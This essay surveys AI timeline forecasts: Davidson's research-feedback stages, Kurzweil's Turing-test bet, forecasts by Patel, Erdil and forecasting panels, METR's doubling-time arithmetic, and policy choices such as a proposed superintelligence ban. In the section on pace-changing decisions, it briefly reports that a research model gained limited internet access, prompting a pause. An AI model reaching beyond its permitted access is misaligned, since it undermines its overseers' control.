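In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates these possibilities by splitting the feedback into stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, so he expects AI to automate AI research sooner. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. A shortage of it hasn't prevented a twofold speed-up, but it could still slow them later.

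### Where the 2029 prediction stands

Kurzweil's prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 looks much better than it did when he made it in 1999. A machine passed an easy version of the test in a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, and when GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of person, they took it for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which has three years left to run, sets a harder test in which three judges interview each candidate for two hours.

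If Kurzweil wins the bet, he will have predicted the date correctly, but partly for the wrong reasons. He expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain, whereas GPT-4.5 learned from text.

Forecasts of broader abilities still differ by decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted superintelligence much sooner than before. Earlier that year Patel would have put it at least most of a decade away, and the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. Two weeks later Patel published a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which the researcher Ege Erdil was more sceptical, giving a 20% chance that an explosive feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

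The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives later dates still. (Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.)

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |
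| The institute's superforecasters | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| The institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

The last three dates are medians. The institute asked its panel to assume the event will happen this century, which makes the panel's dates earlier. On the other hand, the panel answered in April and May, before the mathematics results that impressed Patel.

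The word "every" also pushes the panel's dates back, because the event does not happen until the last occupation meets the condition. METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several powers of ten. But if AI's time horizon is a thousand times shorter in one kind of work than in another, it is only ten doublings behind, or about five years at 196 days per doubling. Uneven ability could therefore explain a twenty-year gap only if AI improves much more slowly in some kinds of work, or if METR's trend does not continue.

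### Decisions that change the pace

All of these dates depend partly on what companies and governments decide. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. From September 20 to October 1, it also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable systems, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes that pause and the safety rules that followed. With a doubling time of 131 days, an eleven-day delay to everything would make METR's horizon about 6% shorter than otherwise, which is too small a difference to see on the chart.

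A law could do much more. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development in the United States and outlaw superintelligent systems. It hasn't passed, and Reason magazine reported in November that Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would target the feedback that METR measured at Anthropic, but developers in other countries could continue. A passive forecaster has to estimate how likely such bills are to pass, while Sanders and Casar see the trend as a reason to pass them.

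The dispute extends to the effects of the forecasts themselves. Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that making frightening outcomes look unavoidable makes them more likely. An investor or a rival company that believes in short timelines has a reason to spend more and hurry. But fear can also slow development. Nguyen and Fithian credit METR's chart with helping to start the campaign for a slowdown, which Sanders and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio joined. They presume the chart has also convinced many people that investing in AI is profitable. Nobody has measured whether such forecasts do more to speed up AI development or to slow it down.

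Companies face the same problem when they decide what to publish. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible because the public can't judge how fast AI is advancing without that evidence.
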